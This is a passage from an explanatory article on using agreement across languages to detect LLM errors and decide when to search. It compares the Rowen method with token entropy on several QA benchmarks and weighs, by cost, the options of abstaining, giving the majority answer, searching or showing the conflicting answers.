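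The choice of second language mattered more. On TruthfulQA, Rowen scored 57.39 with Chinese, 52.26 with French and 50.55 with German. Ding and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance, since languages that share more cultural references may also share more misconceptions, but three languages are too few to establish that. German answers may simply have matched the English ones more often, so the same threshold triggered fewer searches. With French or German, the language check would also have scored lower than LUQ.

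A distant language suits a system that searches when answers disagree better than one that abstains, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary search in the first case but makes the system withhold a correct answer in the second.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues got much worse results with Llama 3.1 8B. They used 500 questions from each of six English datasets and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. The table compares Rowen's language check with mean token entropy, which is the model's average uncertainty about each next token in a single answer. The AUROC columns show how well each score identified questions the model could answer without a search.

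| Questions | Accuracy, never search | Accuracy, always search | Accuracy, Rowen | Accuracy, token entropy | AUROC, Rowen | AUROC, token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 49.8% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 19.6% | 31.4% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.6% | 65.0% | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 44.4% | 37.8% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
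| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 35.4% | 41.0% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Rowen's score was no better than chance on any set. The accuracy of a classifier trained on it always equalled the share of questions that the model got right without a search, so the classifier seems to have labelled every question as one the model could answer. Rowen's answers were still sometimes more accurate than those of the other methods, but they were also long, and a long answer is more likely to contain the right words.

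This test isn't a fair trial of the idea, because it used a Llama model, and Ding and colleagues had excluded those for writing poor Chinese. They used Qwen models in their own tests of open models. The failure does show that a check across languages can become uninformative when the model is weak in the second language. Token entropy took at most two calls per question.

Both methods also have to beat simpler policies. On Natural Questions, always searching was as accurate as Rowen and took one call per question instead of 29.5. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) used only the type of question to decide whether to search, without calling the model first. With the same Llama model, this reached 49.6% on Natural Questions and 64.0% on TriviaQA, also with one call per question. When a search takes few resources, a check that needs many model calls saves little by avoiding it.

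### Choosing a response to disagreement

After a disagreement, a system can abstain, give the majority answer, search for evidence, or show the conflict to the user. As with any confidence threshold, the choice depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a wrong answer costs W and a withheld one costs H, giving a majority answer that is right with probability p costs (1 − p)W on average, so the system should give it when

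$$p>1-\frac{H}{W}$$

If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a withheld one, the threshold for answering is 0.75. In the earlier example with four languages and no shared errors, the majority answer is right 77% of the time when three languages agree, but about 30% when fewer than three do (my own arithmetic, with ties broken at random). The system should therefore show the majority answer after a three-to-one split and abstain after any other disagreement.

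Searching and showing the conflict can each lead to a right answer, a wrong one or none. The figures in this example are invented. In a group of disagreements, the majority answer is right 60% of the time, and a withheld answer has a cost of 1. A search has a cost of 0.1 and leads to a right answer in 75% of cases, a wrong one in 10% and an abstention in 15%. Reading a conflict has a cost to the user of 0.2, and 50% of users settle on the right answer, 15% on a wrong one and 35% on none. The average costs in the table follow from these figures (own arithmetic).

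| Response | Wrong answer costs 1 | Costs 2.5 | Costs 4 | Costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Give the majority answer | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 8.00 |
| Search, then answer or abstain | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 2.25 |
| Show the conflict | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 3.55 |

After a disagreement, searching is the best response until a wrong answer is 7.5 times as bad as a withheld one, and abstaining is best beyond that. If the system can't search, it should give the majority answer when a wrong answer is less than 2.2 times as bad as a withheld one, show the conflicting answers when it is 2.2 to 3 times as bad, and abstain when it is more than 3 times as bad.

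**Returning the majority answer** requires no further model calls, since the system already has the answers. It works best when the model has learned the fact but recalls it unreliably, and badly when languages the model handles poorly outvote those it handles well. The probability p should therefore be estimated separately for each kind of split, using questions with known answers.

When the answers disagree, the system can search for documents. These can supply a fact that the model never learned, which a vote among the answers cannot do, but they can also mislead the model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) studied a model that grades answers, looks up documents when it is uncertain, and abstains if it is still too uncertain. Depending on the question set, the documents reduced Qwen3-8B's uncertainty on 68% to 85% of items and increased it on 14% to 29%, often because the extracts were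 only partly relevant or contradicted each other.

The second chance to abstain matters most when mistakes are very harmful. If a stricter rule in the invented example cut wrong answers after a search from 10% to 3% by withholding the other 7%, the expected penalty for searching would be 0.92, slightly less than the penalty for abstaining immediately, even with a penalty of 20 for a wrong answer (own arithmetic).

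Showing the conflicting answers suits users who can check them, such as a librarian who can look up two conflicting dates. It also suits questions whose answer depends on the country, if the system labels each answer with the place where it applies. The display should be in the user's language and say how the answers split, for example that three answers named the Godavari and one the Krishna. Showing the conflict is a poor choice when someone needs the dose of a medicine and can't tell which of two figures is safe. In that case it is better for the system to abstain and refer the user to a pharmacist.
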